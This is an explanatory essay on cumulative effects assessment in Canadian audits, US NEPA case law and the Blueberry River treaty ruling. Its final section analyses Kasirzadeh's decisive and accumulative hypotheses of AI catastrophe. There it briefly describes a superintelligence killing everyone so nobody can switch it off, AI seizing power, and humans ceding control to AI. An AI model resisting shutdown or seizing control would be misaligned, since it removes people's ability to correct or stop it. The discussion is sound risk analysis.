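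The ministry has a point, because an amount of sediment that is harmless in one stream might ruin another. Duinker and Greig agree that ecological thresholds are difficult and sometimes impossible to determine. But graduated responses depend on a kind of threshold too, because each step has to begin at some level. Publishing a range, or several warning levels, would deal with false precision better than publishing no figure. The ministry also said that laws, plans and policies already defined acceptable conditions, which is hard to reconcile with the auditors finding no such definition for the 13 values.

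The auditors expected full implementation of the framework by 2021, while the ministry said it would be in place across the province by April 2016. In its public response, the Government of British Columbia promised a policy on cumulative effects by the autumn of 2015 and a manual the following April. It also accepted the need to consider development by region instead of one project at a time. The Office of the Auditor General of B.C.'s *Annual Follow-up Report* (2025) covers only audits from 2019 to 2023, so it does not show whether the ministry kept these promises.

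### Audits since 2020

The law in Canada's Northwest Territories requires an independent environmental audit at least every five years, which must examine how well public bodies monitor cumulative impacts. SENES Consultants' *NWT Environmental Audit* (2005) reported that in 1992 the federal government had promised the Gwich'in, an Indigenous people, a way to monitor these impacts, but that there was still no comprehensive programme thirteen years later.

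By the time of ERM Canada's *2025 Northwest Territories Environmental Audit* (2025), the territory had a monitoring programme and had completed, early that year, a framework for setting the programme's priorities and analysing cumulative impacts. ERM Canada found progress since the previous audit but judged that the framework was still of limited use across the territory. It attributed the remaining gaps mainly to shortages of resources and capacity. Cabin Radio's *Audit sets out how NWT's environmental regulatory system can improve* adds that the auditors found no standard monitoring techniques suited to cumulative impacts, and that organisations collaborated inconsistently.

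The audit also checked progress on the 40 recommendations from 2020, which covered the whole regulatory system. Eight had received an adequate response, 17 were partly in place and 15 were outstanding.

The territorial government's press release, *2025 NWT Environmental Audit Confirms Ongoing Improvements to Environmental Regulatory System* (2025), emphasised that the audit identified no new significant concerns. ERM Canada also expressed high overall confidence in the regulation of impacts in the Mackenzie Valley, which covers most of the territory. Regulators may well handle individual permits competently while knowing too little about the combined effect of the activities they permit. The monitoring programme is still trying to help the boards that issue water licences and land-use permits take cumulative impacts into account, and its plan for 2026 to 2030 includes meetings with them (NWT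 CIMP, 2026).

A federal audit found a similar shortage of information, though it examined endangered species rather than cumulative effects. In *Protection of critical habitat for species at risk undermined by incomplete information* (2025), the Office of the Auditor General of Canada concluded that incomplete information and insufficient monitoring were undermining three federal bodies' efforts to identify and monitor the habitat these species need. Without that information, an assessor can't say how much more habitat a species can safely lose.

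### Would better practice be enough?

Several of these failures don't count against the idea of cumulative assessment. In British Columbia, officials had no clear mandate to carry it out, though a mandate alone wouldn't have solved the problem. American agencies had had a mandate for more than a decade when they wrote the assessments that McCold and Holman examined, and most of those assessments didn't mention cumulative effects.

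Incentives probably explain part of this. Duinker and Greig argue that developers want approval at the lowest cost and can reasonably ask why they should pay to study other people's future projects. American agencies have a similar reason to find no significant effects, because finding them leads to more expensive analysis or to changes in the project.

Duinker and Greig would make governments responsible for assessing whole regions. Developers who used the results would pay part of the cost, and small projects would no longer need to do most of the work. This would remove developers' conflict of interest, but a government that wants the investment would still have one. The approach also needs political commitment. They mention a framework of this kind that planners worked on for the Oak Ridges Moraine, an ecologically sensitive area in southern Ontario, but that nobody put into practice.

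The Northwest Territories had a legal mandate and regular outside audits, yet the programme lacked staff, money and consistent data. More funding would help with all three, but it can't fill gaps in past records. If nobody recorded the size of a fish stock before the first dam was built, the assessor may never know it.

Other difficulties would remain even for a willing and well-funded agency. Some thresholds become clear only after people have crossed them. Duinker and Greig cite north Atlantic cod, which fishing pushed into a state from which recovery is difficult. The available methods may also fall short. The Council describes a 1987 review of 90 methods for analysing cumulative effects, in which none of the 12 most promising met all the reviewers' criteria. Most were good at describing the problem but poor at quantifying it. Computing has improved greatly since then, but better software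 can't make up for not knowing where a threshold lies.

Cumulative assessment also doesn't determine who should cut back. In the stream example, it shows that the mine and the farms together would push the sediment over the limit, but not which of them should take less water. The Council describes a version of this problem in which a proposed project is acceptable, but a later, uncertain one would take the total over the threshold. The agency must then decide whether to restrict the first project to leave room for the second. In 1997 the Council called this situation "generally unexplored".

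It is also unclear how much good a better assessment would do. The American reviewers graded documents, and the Canadian auditors examined laws, plans, files and monitoring. Their findings show that officials often did the work badly or not at all, but not how many more fish would have survived if officials had done it well.

Air pollution assessment shows that the method can work under the right conditions. To decide whether a new source would break US air-quality standards, analysts model its emissions together with those of existing sources up to 50 kilometres away. They also include sources that have a permit but haven't started operating, and sources that have only applied for one. They then compare the combined concentration with a legal limit based on harm to health or the environment. They can do this because the pollutants are measurable, the law sets numerical limits, and the permit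 system lists the other sources. For most of the 18 values in northwestern British Columbia, officials had neither a limit nor measurements.

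## What courts have required of cumulative assessment

The National Environmental Policy Act requires American agencies to study effects but not to choose the least harmful option. Judges therefore can't use it to block a dam on the grounds that it would kill too many fish, but they can send an inadequate study back to the agency and cancel the approval that relied on it.

The Act is short and doesn't explain how far a study must reach, so courts worked out much of this case by case. The Supreme Court hears few such cases, so most of the rules come from the regional appeals courts, called circuits, whose rulings bind only their own region. Schultz recounts that these courts had made cumulative assessment an enforceable duty by the early 1990s.

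### Do other people's projects count?

The Army Corps of Engineers proposed to dump waste in the sea off Connecticut. It studied the plan on its own, although several other public and private bodies had pending proposals to dump waste there or nearby. In NRDC v. Callaway (1975), the Second Circuit held that the Corps had to consider these proposals together with its own. The regulations that define a cumulative impact did not exist yet, so the judges relied largely on what Congress had intended when it passed the National Environmental Policy Act.

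The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission licenses hydroelectric projects. In LaFlamme v. FERC (1988), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that the Commission had to assess all the existing and proposed projects in the watershed, rather than single projects in isolation.

Agencies objected that they had no power over other people's projects. The Forest Service made this argument about a forest plan in Resources Limited v. Robertson (1993), but the Ninth Circuit rejected it because the regulations plainly covered non-federal actions. The court did, however, let the Service postpone analyzing those actions until it was planning particular timber sales. In 2025, the Supreme Court accepted a version of the argument about control.

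Schultz notes that challengers generally did better when they pointed to a particular species or place than when they complained that more development is worse. In a 1988 case about offshore oil, for example, the D.C. Circuit required the Interior Department to consider how projects in both the Pacific and Alaskan regions would affect whales and fish that migrate between them.

### Do plans that nobody has proposed count?

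In Kleppe v. Sierra Club (1976), the Sierra Club wanted the Interior Department to write one impact statement for coal development across the Northern Great Plains. The Supreme Court refused to order one because the department was dealing with individual coal projects and had not proposed a regional programme. The Court held that an agency needs a joint statement only when several proposals pending before it would together affect the same region, and it left agencies to decide what counts as a region. Justice Marshall, who dissented in part, objected that a study that starts only after a formal proposal comes too late to shape it.

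Fritiofson v. Alexander (1985) concerned what a single study must cover. The Army Corps of Engineers had assessed a permit to fill part of a wetland on Galveston Island, Texas. Losing that part would not have been biologically significant, but more development on the island was foreseeable. The Fifth Circuit ruled that the Corps had to count this future wetland development, even where nobody had yet proposed a specific project.

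The two rulings are compatible because they concern different documents. A joint statement evaluates several actions, so each must be definite enough to evaluate. A cumulative effects analysis evaluates one action against an expected background, for which a forecast is enough. The Supreme Court noted in Kleppe that the Sierra Club had not challenged any particular impact statement, so the Court did not decide what a single statement must take into account. As a result, every agency has to consider the regional picture, but often none has to write a study of the region.

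### Can an agency split a project in two?

In Thomas v. Peterson (1985), the Forest Service planned a road so that loggers could reach timber in a national forest. It assessed the road without the timber sales that were the reason for building it, and found no significant effect. The Ninth Circuit ruled that the Service had to study the road and the sales together because they were clearly connected. *Turning a Blind Eye to the Environment* (Woolverton, 2021) describes the harm a combined study would reveal, including the loss of wolf habitat and sediment in the Salmon River.

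Courts usually detect this practice, called segmentation, by asking whether each part has "independent utility", meaning that it would be worth doing without the other. A road that leads only to uncut timber fails the test because it would not be worth building unless someone cut the timber. A bridge passes if it would carry local traffic even if nobody later builds a bypass. Federal highway rules also require a road study to run between logical end points, which makes it harder to divide a long highway into short stretches that each look harmless.

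The test checks whether projects depend on each other, so it doesn't detect combined harm. Two mines on the same river pass if each would be worth digging without the other, even if together they badly harm the fish. The four appeal services at the tribunal would pass too. A ban on segmentation therefore can't replace the duty to count other people's projects.

### Can the study wait?

Agencies often approve a programme before anyone knows exactly what it will involve. In Conner v. Burford (1988), the Bureau of Land Management and the Forest Service had approved oil and gas leases in two national forests. The companies had not yet decided where to drill, so the agencies planned to study the effects later. The Ninth Circuit ruled that the agencies should have prepared an impact statement before approving the leases. Otherwise, as they approved one lease after another, the cumulative effects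 could become significant before anyone noticed.

City of Tenakee Springs v. Clough (1990) concerned logging in the Tongass National Forest in Alaska. The Forest Service had already announced further timber sales but had not analysed their combined effects. It argued that its 1979 forest plan had covered the subject. The Ninth Circuit found that the plan was too general and predated a law requiring the agency to consider people who live off the forest's fish and game. The Service then offered to do the analysis when it next revised the plan. The court rejected this too, because the Act requires the study to come before the action.

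An agency writing a regional plan can leave the analysis of cumulative effects to individual projects, then say at the project stage that the plan already dealt with them. Some legal scholars call this a "shell game". Courts have allowed agencies some choice about when to analyze cumulative effects, as the 1993 forest case shows, but have generally required some analysis at both stages.

### Why agencies lost

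Smith (2006), in *Cumulative Impact Assessment under the National Environmental Policy Act*, examined 25 Ninth Circuit opinions from a ten-year period on challenges to agencies' cumulative analyses. The challengers won 60 per cent of the cases, and eight of 11 in the later years. Agencies lost mainly because they had no cumulative analysis, left out obvious projects, or asserted without evidence that there would be no cumulative effects. Smith found that they rarely lost because of imperfections in a serious analysis.

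Schultz looked at appeals court rulings on the Forest Service between 1998 and 2009. The Service lost 13 of 19 cases in the Ninth Circuit and won all three in the Tenth. Its most common failing was not properly analysing other past, present or foreseeable projects. Schultz's results aren't fully independent confirmation of Smith's, because the two studies overlap in period and court and probably share some cases. Neither study can show how many assessments were inadequate, because the assessments challenged in court aren't a random sample.

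One of the cases concerned a timber sale at Cuddy Mountain in Idaho, where three other sales were due in the same roadless area. The Forest Service wrote that there was "some risk" that the remaining old forest would be too small for the species that depended on it. It did not say how much old forest each sale would remove, or whether several sales would affect the same woodpeckers' home ranges. In 1998, the Ninth Circuit ruled that such general statements were inadequate unless the agency explained why it couldn't be more definite. This requirement is fairly modest, because the agency might have met it by honestly explaining what it couldn't find out.

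### The federal rules disappear twice

In 2017, President Trump ordered the Council on Environmental Quality to reduce unnecessary burdens and delays in environmental review. In July 2020, the Council removed cumulative effects from its regulations. Under the new rule, agencies were generally to ignore effects that were remote in time or place or resulted from a long chain of causes.

Woolverton argues that the change contradicted more than forty years of case law, and that under the new rule nobody would have considered the combined harm in Thomas v. Peterson. The example is doubtful, because the 2020 rule still required agencies to consider connected actions, and the road and the timber sales were connected. The rule was a greater threat to the review of combined harm in cases like Fritiofson, where the other development was independent of the permit.

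Under President Biden, the Council restored the requirement in 2022 and kept it when it revised the regulations in 2024. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 1977 order that had directed the Council to issue regulations. The Council then removed the requirement a second time by withdrawing all its rules under the Act in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025). It made the withdrawal final, without changes, on 8 January 2026. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Council had concluded that it lacked authority to bind other agencies.

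That legal argument is about who may write the rules, and it has some support. A divided panel of the D.C. Circuit had said much the same in November 2024, as had a federal judge in North Dakota in February 2025. But the Council also told agencies how to write their own replacement rules. Its February 2025 guidance, described in *After Cumulative Effects* (Paterson, 2026), directed them to consider "reasonably foreseeable effects" and pointed out that the Act does not use the term "cumulative effects".

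### The railway in Utah

The Supreme Court decided Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County on 29 May 2025. Seven Utah counties wanted an 88-mile railway linking the Uinta Basin to the national rail network, so that the basin's crude oil could reach distant refineries. The Surface Transportation Board, which approves new railway lines, wrote an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages and approved the project in 2021. Eagle County in Colorado and several environmental groups sued.

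The D.C. Circuit cancelled the approval in 2023, partly because the Board had not adequately analysed the effects of the oil wells the railway would encourage or the refineries that would process the oil. The railway's undisputed purpose was to expand oil production, and the Board had the power to reject it if the environmental harm outweighed the benefits. The court concluded that the Board had to study these effects even though it could not regulate them.

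All eight Supreme Court justices who took part disagreed. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, started from the Act's wording, which concerns the effects of the "proposed action". The proposal was for a railway, and the wells and refineries were separate projects that other companies might build. The Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025) explains that the agency did not have to assess these projects just because they were foreseeable, or even because they depended on the railway. An agency may draw a "manageable line" around its own project, and courts must accept the line if it is reasonable.

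Justice Sotomayor, writing for three justices, reached the same result on narrower grounds. A railway must carry any lawful freight that customers ask it to, so the Board could not have rejected this railway because of the harm that oil does. Since the Board could not act on information about that harm, the Act did not require the Board to collect it.

### Delay and speculation

Kavanaugh also gave practical reasons. As SCOTUSblog reported, he wrote that fewer projects are now finished, or even started, and that those that go ahead cost more. He described the Act as a "legislative acorn" that had grown into a "judicial oak". He added that people who sue under it may not always be motivated by concern for the environment.

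This objection is especially strong against cumulative assessment. A duty to study one railway has a fairly natural end, but a cumulative assessment can nearly always include one more foreseeable project. A developer has to pay staff and interest while a court decides whether the assessment covers enough projects, so an opponent can defeat a project by prolonging the argument, even if the project would have passed a perfect review.

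The delay can also harm the environment, because a stalled wind farm isn't replacing any coal and an overgrown forest can burn in the meantime. The Breakthrough Institute's *The Procedural Hangover* found that forest management projects attracted more litigation under the Act than any other kind, and that courts halted the work in nearly a quarter of rulings on clearing flammable vegetation from fire-prone areas. For energy projects, the median time between final approval and the last court decision was three years.

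Kranz and Perls (2025), in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, reply that the Act seldom delays projects significantly, and that understaffed agencies and overlapping standards are often to blame when it does. The two accounts are compatible, because the three-year figure describes projects that ended up in court. The Act applies to more than 100,000 federal actions a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025), and a small share could face very long delays while most face none. Neither side measures how much of the delay comes from cumulative analysis. The delays are serious enough that anyone proposing a similar duty elsewhere should say where the study ends and how quickly a court has to rule on it.

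Speculation is a separate problem, because errors multiply along a chain of forecasts. If estimates of the number of new wells and the pollution from each could both be off by a factor of two, the estimate of total pollution could be off by a factor of four. The Court described the effects of future drilling as speculative and too distant from the railway. But Kavanaugh acknowledged, in a footnote quoted in Spencer Fane's *The National Environmental Policy Act’s Scope Is Limited*, that the Board had forecast how many wells the railway might add. Speculation is therefore a stronger objection to courts demanding ever more detail than to making a rough forecast.

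The Court also reasoned that other federal, state, local and tribal authorities would review the wells and refineries. Kranz and Perls object that the Court offered no evidence for this, and that most federal environmental laws regulate one source and one pollutant at a time. On cumulative harm, this is the weakest part of the Court's reasoning, because even if a different authority carefully reviews each well and refinery, someone still has to assess their combined effects.

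Paterson challenges the link between studying an effect and controlling it. In Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council (1989), the Supreme Court expected an agency to discuss ways of reducing harm even though the Act doesn't require anyone to adopt them. On this view, a study also serves the public and other officials, who may be able to act where the agency can't. Sotomayor accepted that the Act has this public purpose but still thought an agency need not study harms it has no power to take into account. The disagreement is partly about who should bear the burden of producing information for the public, which takes up the agency's time and costs the developer money.

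### What is left of the duty

Spencer Fane points out that neither opinion in Seven County contains the phrase "cumulative effects". The case also involved a different kind of effect from the older cases. The railway would have helped to cause the drilling and refining, whereas in Callaway the Corps did not cause anyone else's dumping, but all the waste was going to the same part of the sea. A court could follow Seven County on activities that a project helps to cause and still require agencies to consider the combined effects of separate projects on the same place.

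The Court made this harder to argue by telling agencies that they need not address "the effects of separate projects". Paterson concludes that cumulative analysis is now optional and warns of "jurisdictional segmentation", in which agencies divide harms by who regulates each activity instead of physically dividing a project. The Congressional Research Service more cautiously calls the ruling a potential departure from the traditional treatment of cumulative impacts, and adds that the departure is "not a given".

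Some agencies changed their practice at once. In its June 2025 impact statement on expanding the Bull Mountains coal mine in Montana, the Interior Department said it had not been obliged to study the effects of burning the coal because it had no control over the burning. In February 2026, the department withdrew more than 80 per cent of its regulations under the Act. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* reports that the new rule removed the requirement to analyse direct, indirect and cumulative impacts, and that the department moved its policies into a handbook.

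Courts have mostly sided with the agencies since the ruling. WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026), a law firm's review of 44 decisions, found that agencies won more than 80 per cent of them. Bloomberg Government's *Environmentalists Push Reluctant Courts to Probe Permit Reviews* (2026) counted only three rulings that had cancelled an agency's action by mid-March. The apparent reversal of the Forest Service's losing record is based on a loose comparison, because WilmerHale counted every kind of dispute under the Act in courts across the country, while Smith and Schultz counted only disputes about cumulative effects, nearly all of them in one circuit.

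These rulings depended heavily on how the agency described its own project. *One Year After Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (O'Connor, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes a Fifth Circuit case about a gas pipeline expansion. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission had already approved replacement compressors and left them out of its review of the expansion. The court accepted that these were separate projects. In a 2026 case about an Arizona mine, the Ninth Circuit likewise allowed the Forest Service to leave out a separate housing development. Neither ruling abolishes the ban on splitting projects (segmentation), but the ban is hard to enforce if judges defer to the agency about what the project is.

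Agencies can still lose in court over cumulative effects. WilmerHale found that courts may rule against an agency that ignores obviously adjacent projects or skips the analysis altogether, much the same failings that Smith identified in 2006. But many of these cases concern decisions made under the old regulations. WilmerHale expects the risk of losing to decline as courts begin to apply the new procedures, many of which no longer call for a separate cumulative analysis.

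### A treaty that limits the total

A Canadian court has ruled that cumulative development can itself be unlawful. The Blueberry River First Nations, an Indigenous community in northeastern British Columbia, have rights to hunt, fish and trap under Treaty 8 of 1899. The treaty also lets the government take up land for purposes such as settlement, mining and logging. In Yahey v. British Columbia (2021), the community argued that the province had taken up so much land, through thousands of separate decisions, that these rights no longer meant much.

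Justice Emily Burke of the province's Supreme Court agreed. The province had argued that it would breach the treaty only if the community had no meaningful ability left to exercise its rights. Burke held that development would breach the treaty if it had significantly diminished those rights, and found that it had. The combined effect of wells, roads and logging licences could breach the treaty even if each one was lawful.

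The best-known evidence in the case was a map showing that, by 2018, about 85 per cent of the disputed area lay within 250 metres of an industrial disturbance. This figure alone is weaker evidence than it seems, because a narrow strip cleared for a seismic survey counts as a disturbance just as a gas plant does, and animals may still live near either. Burke also relied on evidence about wildlife and on members' accounts of places where they could no longer hunt or trap as they once had. She found that the province lacked an adequate way to manage cumulative effects on treaty rights, which is consistent with the auditors' findings in the northwest six years earlier.

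Burke ruled that the province could not keep authorising activities that added to the breach, but gave the two sides six months to negotiate first. The province did not appeal. In a January 2023 agreement, it limited new disturbance from oil and gas in the area to 750 hectares a year and promised a restoration fund of 200 million Canadian dollars. Under that limit, the total disturbed area could still grow by up to 7,500 hectares in a decade unless restoration keeps pace.

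### Studying the total or limiting it

Suppose a river can bear 200 units of pollution and already receives 190, and a new factory would add 15. Under a duty to study, the agency can approve the factory as long as it identifies the other sources, publishes a forecast of 205 units and explains its decision. If the law instead sets a limit of 200, the agency has to refuse the factory, require a cleaner one, or get other sources to cut at least five units.

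Publishing the forecast can still change the outcome, since the developer may redesign the factory to avoid a public fight, or voters may object. But a court can't require either. In Utah Environmental Congress v. Richmond (2007), the challengers said the Forest Service had not realistically analysed a project's effects on water and fish. The Tenth Circuit found the agency's models adequate and saw the complaint as a disagreement with the decision itself.

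A limit is more powerful but also more dangerous to get wrong. If the river could really bear 300 units, the limit would block a harmless factory and its jobs. Somebody also has to choose the number and divide the remaining room among the applicants. Burke did neither of these things. She found that the province had exceeded the limit but did not say exactly what the limit was, and she left the two sides to negotiate the details. Her ruling also came only after decades of damage.

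A duty to study cumulative effects is easier to apply than a limit on them when nobody knows where the limit lies, but a limit is of little use unless someone studies the total effect. Burke needed evidence of the combined effect of the wells, roads and logging to find a breach. The two kinds of rule also differ in how easily a government can drop them. The Council on Environmental Quality removed the American requirement twice in five years by changing its own regulations. British Columbia can't repeal Treaty 8, because Canada's constitution protects treaty rights.

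## Decisive and accumulative AI catastrophe

In the Blueberry River case, thousands of lawful wells, roads and logging licences together breached a treaty, although none did so alone. Kasirzadeh argues that AI could destroy civilisation in a similar way, through many harms that each look survivable.

### Two hypotheses

According to Kasirzadeh, most writing about existential risk from AI assumes what she calls the decisive hypothesis. On this view, the risk is that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence, could bring about "abrupt large-scale events" that cause human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. In a well-known example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips might kill everyone so that nobody can switch it off, or turn human bodies into paperclips.

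Her alternative is the accumulative hypothesis, in which "a series of smaller, lower-severity disruptions" gradually weakens society's resilience until a triggering event causes an unrecoverable collapse. Kasirzadeh argues that researchers have neglected this possibility, and that there is "no inherent reason" to consider it less plausible than the decisive one. She does not claim that every AI catastrophe would happen this way.

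She quotes a passage by Toby Ord as evidence that the decisive view is standard. In it, Ord reserves the word "catastrophe" for "a single decisive event", which excludes "any combination of events that is bad in sum". He adds that an existential catastrophe "must by its very nature be the decisive moment of human history", and calls it "the point where we failed".

Kasirzadeh compares the two hypotheses on three points:

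| | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the disturbance | One superintelligence | Many AI systems, each causing local disruption |
| How it spreads | Rapidly, through nearly every part of society | Along particular routes, through clusters of connected institutions |
| How the catastrophe develops | Immediate acceleration in one direction | Gradual build-up of interacting disruptions that wear down resilience |

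These features need not go together. If most governments relied on one company's model, the model could slowly degrade their decisions, a gradual harm from a single source. Trading programs from a thousand firms could crash the markets in an afternoon, an abrupt harm from many sources. Two options on each of three points give eight combinations, and Kasirzadeh's hypotheses describe two of them.

Other writers use Kasirzadeh's terms differently. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey, divides "systemic" risks into decisive and accumulative ones, and covers misaligned AI separately. Its accumulative risks include mass unemployment and the concentration of power. Li and colleagues contrast accumulative risks with existential ones, so someone could accept their argument about everyday AI use and still reject Kasirzadeh's hypothesis.

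### A perfect storm in 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a thought experiment called the "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

By 2040 in this scenario, AI assistants and internet-connected devices run much of daily life. Propaganda tailored to each person has degraded public debate, and people can't be sure a message from a friend is real. Criminals break into smart fridges and mirrors to steal identities, and networks of hacked devices attack power and communications systems. Small laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Both democracies and dictatorships watch their citizens constantly, and people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest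 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. The United States and China lead rival blocs with separate technologies and financial systems.

In this scenario, civilisation survives the earlier harms, but then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity, fragile markets crash, and riots break out. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order. Faults in AI systems spread to hospitals and communications, while governments are too busy with problems at home to organise a global response. Regional conflicts then grow into larger wars, and civilisation may collapse permanently.

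Kasirzadeh supports some of these links with evidence or a causal mechanism, and simply stipulates others:

| Link | Support she offers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance makes people censor themselves | Earlier studies, including research in Uganda and Zimbabwe | Argued |
| AI helps small laboratories make deadlier pathogens | A company's research on AI and poisons similar to the nerve agent VX | Partly argued, since poisons aren't pathogens |
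| Automation eliminates nearly 40% of jobs, and too few new ones appear | General research on automation, but no basis for the figure | Stipulated |
| Attackers black out three continents at once | A description of increasingly powerful networks of hacked devices | Stipulated |
| The blackouts crash the markets | Research on failures that spread through power grids and other networks | Mechanism argued, scale stipulated |
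| Distrust prevents a joint response | An account of how disinformation divides people | Mechanism argued, strength stipulated |
| Wars spread and the collapse becomes permanent | Desperation and opportunism as motives for war | Stipulated |

A thought experiment can rely on stipulations, but the last row matters most because an existential catastrophe is by definition unrecoverable. The story ends with "the potential for irreversible collapse", with no explanation of what would stop the survivors from rebuilding.

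The attack is also too large to illustrate the argument well. Kasirzadeh writes elsewhere that once systems are fragile enough, "a modest perturbation" could bring them down. Simultaneous blackouts on three continents are not modest, and might devastate a healthy society too. A better illustration would show why the society of 2040 could not survive a trigger that today's society easily could, such as a regional power cut.

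Some of the background harms also play no clear part in the ending. Nobody releases one of the new pathogens during the crisis, and Kasirzadeh doesn't explain how the loss of privacy makes the blackouts worse. The public never fights back, an omission that Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, considers a major weakness. Kasirzadeh's general diagram of the accumulative path allows for temporary recoveries, but MISTER has none.

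### From social harm to collapse

The scenario illustrates a more general argument, which has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Social harms from AI weaken the institutions and systems that keep society stable.
2. These harms interact and make one another worse.
3. A society that is weak enough can pass a point of no return, after which a trigger causes permanent collapse.
4. Therefore, assessors should not treat social and existential risks separately.

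Premise 1 is true of some harms but not all. A biased hiring program wrongs the people it rejects without making banks or power grids more fragile. Kasirzadeh accepts this and limits MISTER to risks that could significantly affect whole systems. But AI can also make institutions stronger, for example by finding flaws in software before criminals do. The premise therefore has to be about AI's net effect, which is much harder to establish than a list of harms.

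Banking illustrates what the premise requires. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, treats financial crises as the model for accumulative risk. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve, and nobody noticed or corrected the gradual loss of resilience. An inspector could have measured those reserves, but no comparable figure exists for public trust or for a government's ability to handle two emergencies at once.

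Premise 2 is stronger than the argument needs. Harms that don't make one another worse can still overwhelm a society if they draw on the same limited capacity, as with the three crises that each required 40 per cent of a country's responders. Kasirzadeh could drop the claim about interaction and keep most of her argument, but she would still have to show that the harms fall on the same institutions at the same time.

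Premise 3 claims both that a weakened system can fail suddenly and that the failure can be permanent. Kasirzadeh supports the first claim with research on tipping points in ecosystems, the climate and electrical networks. Evidence of sudden failure does little to support the second, because a power grid can fail within minutes and be working again in a few days, and banking systems have recovered from many crises.

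Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) insist on this separation in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* They argue that each step from a local failure to an existential outcome needs its own supporting evidence. Even an unprecedented global disaster need not kill everyone, because people live in many places and in different circumstances. Survivors could recover without reproducing today's institutions, as long as they had enough capacity to build some kind of viable future.

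Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion is only partly justified. An assessor of existential risk would have good reason to study social harms that weaken hospitals, governments or food supplies, but much less reason to study the biased hiring program, however unjust it is. Kasirzadeh goes further and recommends giving "equal attention" to how social risks compound. That would require an estimate of how much of the total risk comes through this route, which she does not offer.

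### Two objections and her replies

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without causing human extinction or a permanent loss of potential. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected than any past civilisation, and cites COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere.

The reply addresses one reason past collapses were survivable, which is that they were local. When one civilisation fell, others carried on elsewhere, whereas a global collapse might leave no unaffected neighbour to help. COVID-19 is an awkward example, because it spread worldwide without causing civilisation to collapse. The same connections that carried the virus also carried vaccines and medical knowledge. To complete the reply, Kasirzadeh would have to explain what survivors would lack, such as fuel, seeds or technical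 skills, and why they could never replace it.

Her position has better support than she gives it. The historical record can't contain a collapse that wiped out humanity, since nobody would be here to study it, so past recoveries are weaker evidence than they appear. Collapse can also still matter even if recovery is likely. For risks such as nuclear war, Ord's working assumption was that a collapse of civilisation was about ten times as likely as direct extinction, and that the chance of recovery was 90 per cent. Permanent collapse would then be about as likely as direct extinction, and counting both would double the total risk.

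The other objection is that the accumulative model is too complex to use, because nobody could track so many small disruptions or predict their combined effect. Kasirzadeh replies that its complexity is an advantage, because society is complicated and the paperclip story leaves out most of what matters. She proposes monitoring and computer simulations to make the model more precise.

This shows that the model may be realistic, but not that anyone can use it. The model allows for temporary recoveries, has no timescale, and leaves the critical thresholds to later work, so it is compatible with either ten good years or ten bad ones. Kasirzadeh would need to say what observations would count against the hypothesis. The decisive view has a similar weakness, since nobody can observe a superintelligent takeover in advance. But developers can at least test an AI model for some of the abilities a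 takeover would require.

Vredenburgh suggests a better answer, based on the stress tests that became important after the 2008 financial crisis. A central bank assumes a shock, such as a sharp fall in house prices, and calculates whether each bank would still have enough money, so it doesn't have to predict which shock will come next. Officials could ask whether hospitals and food suppliers would cope with a two-week power cut, without having to model every way AI might have weakened them. Such a test would reveal fragility but could not show how much of it was due to AI.

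### Hard cases

Suppose a superintelligence seizes power in 2040 and succeeds only because governments are already weak and divided. The catastrophe spreads everywhere from a single source, which fits the decisive hypothesis, but a healthier society would have stopped it, which fits the accumulative one. Both descriptions are accurate, and leaving out either would omit something that people could have prevented.

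A slow decline with no triggering event fits neither the decisive nor the accumulative hypothesis. For example, people might hand one decision after another to AI systems until they can no longer take back control. Sienicki and Sienicki count this as a possible existential outcome, provided the loss of influence is permanent. Kasirzadeh's definition of the accumulative hypothesis excludes it by requiring a triggering event, which is odd for a hypothesis meant to cover gradual paths.

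MISTER is hard to classify because a single attack follows years of erosion. One way to classify it is to ask what the same attack would have done to a healthy society. If it would have caused permanent collapse anyway, the erosion made no difference and the catastrophe was decisive. If an ordinary shock, such as a storm, could have brought down the weakened society, the erosion was the main problem and the attack only affected when the collapse happened. Between these two cases, both the erosion and the attack matter. For example, if the attack has a 1 per cent chance of permanently destroying a healthy society and a 20 per cent chance of permanently destroying a weakened one, about 19 in 20 of the collapses in the weakened society would require both.

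Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to the steady build-up of nuclear arsenals, while Vredenburgh uses nuclear war as an example of decisive risk. Each additional weapon may slightly raise the probability of war, but a war would do its damage all at once, whereas in MISTER the damage itself accumulates.

### Was Ord's view decisive?

An accumulative path that ends in a trigger can also be decisive in Ord's sense, because the passage Kasirzadeh quotes is about what counts as a catastrophe, not what causes one. Ord excludes a collection of misfortunes that are merely bad in total, but a final collapse that destroys humanity's potential is a single event even if its causes built up over thirty years. MISTER would qualify if its collapse proved permanent.

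Ord's other descriptions don't require speed either. In a 2019 talk, he gave extinction, a ruined world and a world under permanent totalitarian rule as examples of existential catastrophe. In each, humanity permanently loses its potential. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes a passage from *The Precipice* in which Ord lists "a slow slide into an AI-controlled future" among the threats from AI. He concentrates on an AI system seizing control because he finds that scenario the most plausible. Kasirzadeh's criticism therefore applies more to Ord's emphasis than to his definition.

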